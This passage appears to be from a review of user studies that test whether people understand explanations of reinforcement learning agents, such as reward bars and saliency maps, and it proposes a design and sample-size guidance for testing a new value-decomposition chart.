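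Baer and colleagues found that ratings tracked accuracy when the explanations were fully correct, but not in the groups with errors. Ratings are therefore a poor way to detect a bad explanation, but new work still reports them. In *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, experts gave a set of causal diagrams an average rating of 4.63 for helping them understand the agents. This rating shows that the experts liked the diagrams, but it is little evidence that they read them correctly.

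The time people take to answer is not a much better measure, because a slow answer could mean careful thought or confusion. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the correlation between a person's total time and their accuracy was 0.325.

### How far the studies agree

We can't use the scores from these three studies to rank the two kinds of split, because the tasks were too different. Reward bars appeared to work in two studies, and a chart of future rewards appeared to fail in the third. But Septon and colleagues asked people to compare reward types that the chart named, while participants in the Ms. Pac-Man goal study had to infer the type of reward from unlabelled amounts, which is much harder. Nobody has yet given the same people the same question with each kind of chart.

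Towers and colleagues claim that their results and Septon's both show poor performance alongside high confidence. They describe Septon's participants as choosing the better of two agents, but the participants ranked the priorities of one agent at a time, and reward bars clearly improved their answers. Both studies do show that asking people's opinions of an explanation is a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it.

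Anderson's and Septon's studies both found that named reward bars helped people say what an agent values. In Anderson's study, this did not reliably help them predict the agent's next move. That is plausible, because the next move also depends on the state and the available alternatives. For example, a driver who values speed above all may still brake behind a lorry.

None of the three studies asked people when an agent's priorities would change, which is the most relevant question for charts meant to show priorities over time. The closest evidence is that 15 of Anderson's participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of those 15, 10 had seen saliency maps.

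### A test for a new explanation

These studies suggest the following design for testing whether people correctly read a chart that splits the courier's value by reward type and by future step.

1. **Choose one claim to test.** For example, people who see the chart should be able to say which reward type decides the robot's route, and at what battery level that changes. Write the answer key from rollouts and from the agent's choices in changed states, so that the chart isn't marking itself.
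2. **Use several agents whose behaviour differs in known ways.** At least two should have mostly negative expected rewards, so that the sign doesn't identify a single agent.
3. **Include questions that catch common misreadings.** A question about the low-battery trip, for example, would catch readers who always pick the longest bar.
4. **Give every group the same recordings of the robot.** One group sees only these, and the others also see the full chart, the chart without names, or the chart without timing. Another useful group sees a chart from a different agent. If they do as well as people with the right chart, nobody is getting much from it. (Tell them afterwards.)
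5. **Teach first, then test.** Let people practise with feedback, check that they understand what a bar means, and test them on new situations without feedback. Add attention checks during the test, which Towers and colleagues regretted leaving out.
6. **Ask about several kinds of knowledge.** *RACCER* (2023) tested separately whether people could predict an agent's actions and whether they understood its preferences. A question about which event comes first would cover timing. A free description of the robot's reasons can reveal people who got the right answers for the wrong reasons, as some of Baer's participants did.
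7. **Record confidence for each answer.** Then report accuracy at each level of confidence, since confident mistakes are the ones most likely to cause harm.

The number of participants matters too. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points if individual scores had a standard deviation of 17.3 points. In the group with fully correct explanations, the standard deviation was 23.7 points. With that much variation in both groups, detecting the same difference with the same probability would take about 94 people in each. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) had between 10 and 14 people per group, most of them experienced gamers, and its design relied on the effects being large.

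Asking each person more questions can't fully replace recruiting more people. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) has a good format for testing named objectives, in which people choose the true one from four descriptions. But its 400 judgments came from 20 people, and a binomial test against the 25% chance rate treats them as 400 independent answers. If one person misunderstands the task, that affects all 20 of their answers. It is safer to calculate a score for each person and compare those scores.

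Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their questions, sample size and main comparison, as Baer and colleagues did. The main comparison should be with the group that saw only the recordings, because people may beat 25% without a chart. The results should also show accuracy for each agent and how often people gave each answer. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, only those breakdowns showed that the 34.9% result came mostly from a minus sign and the 46.5% result partly from a habit of answering "survive".
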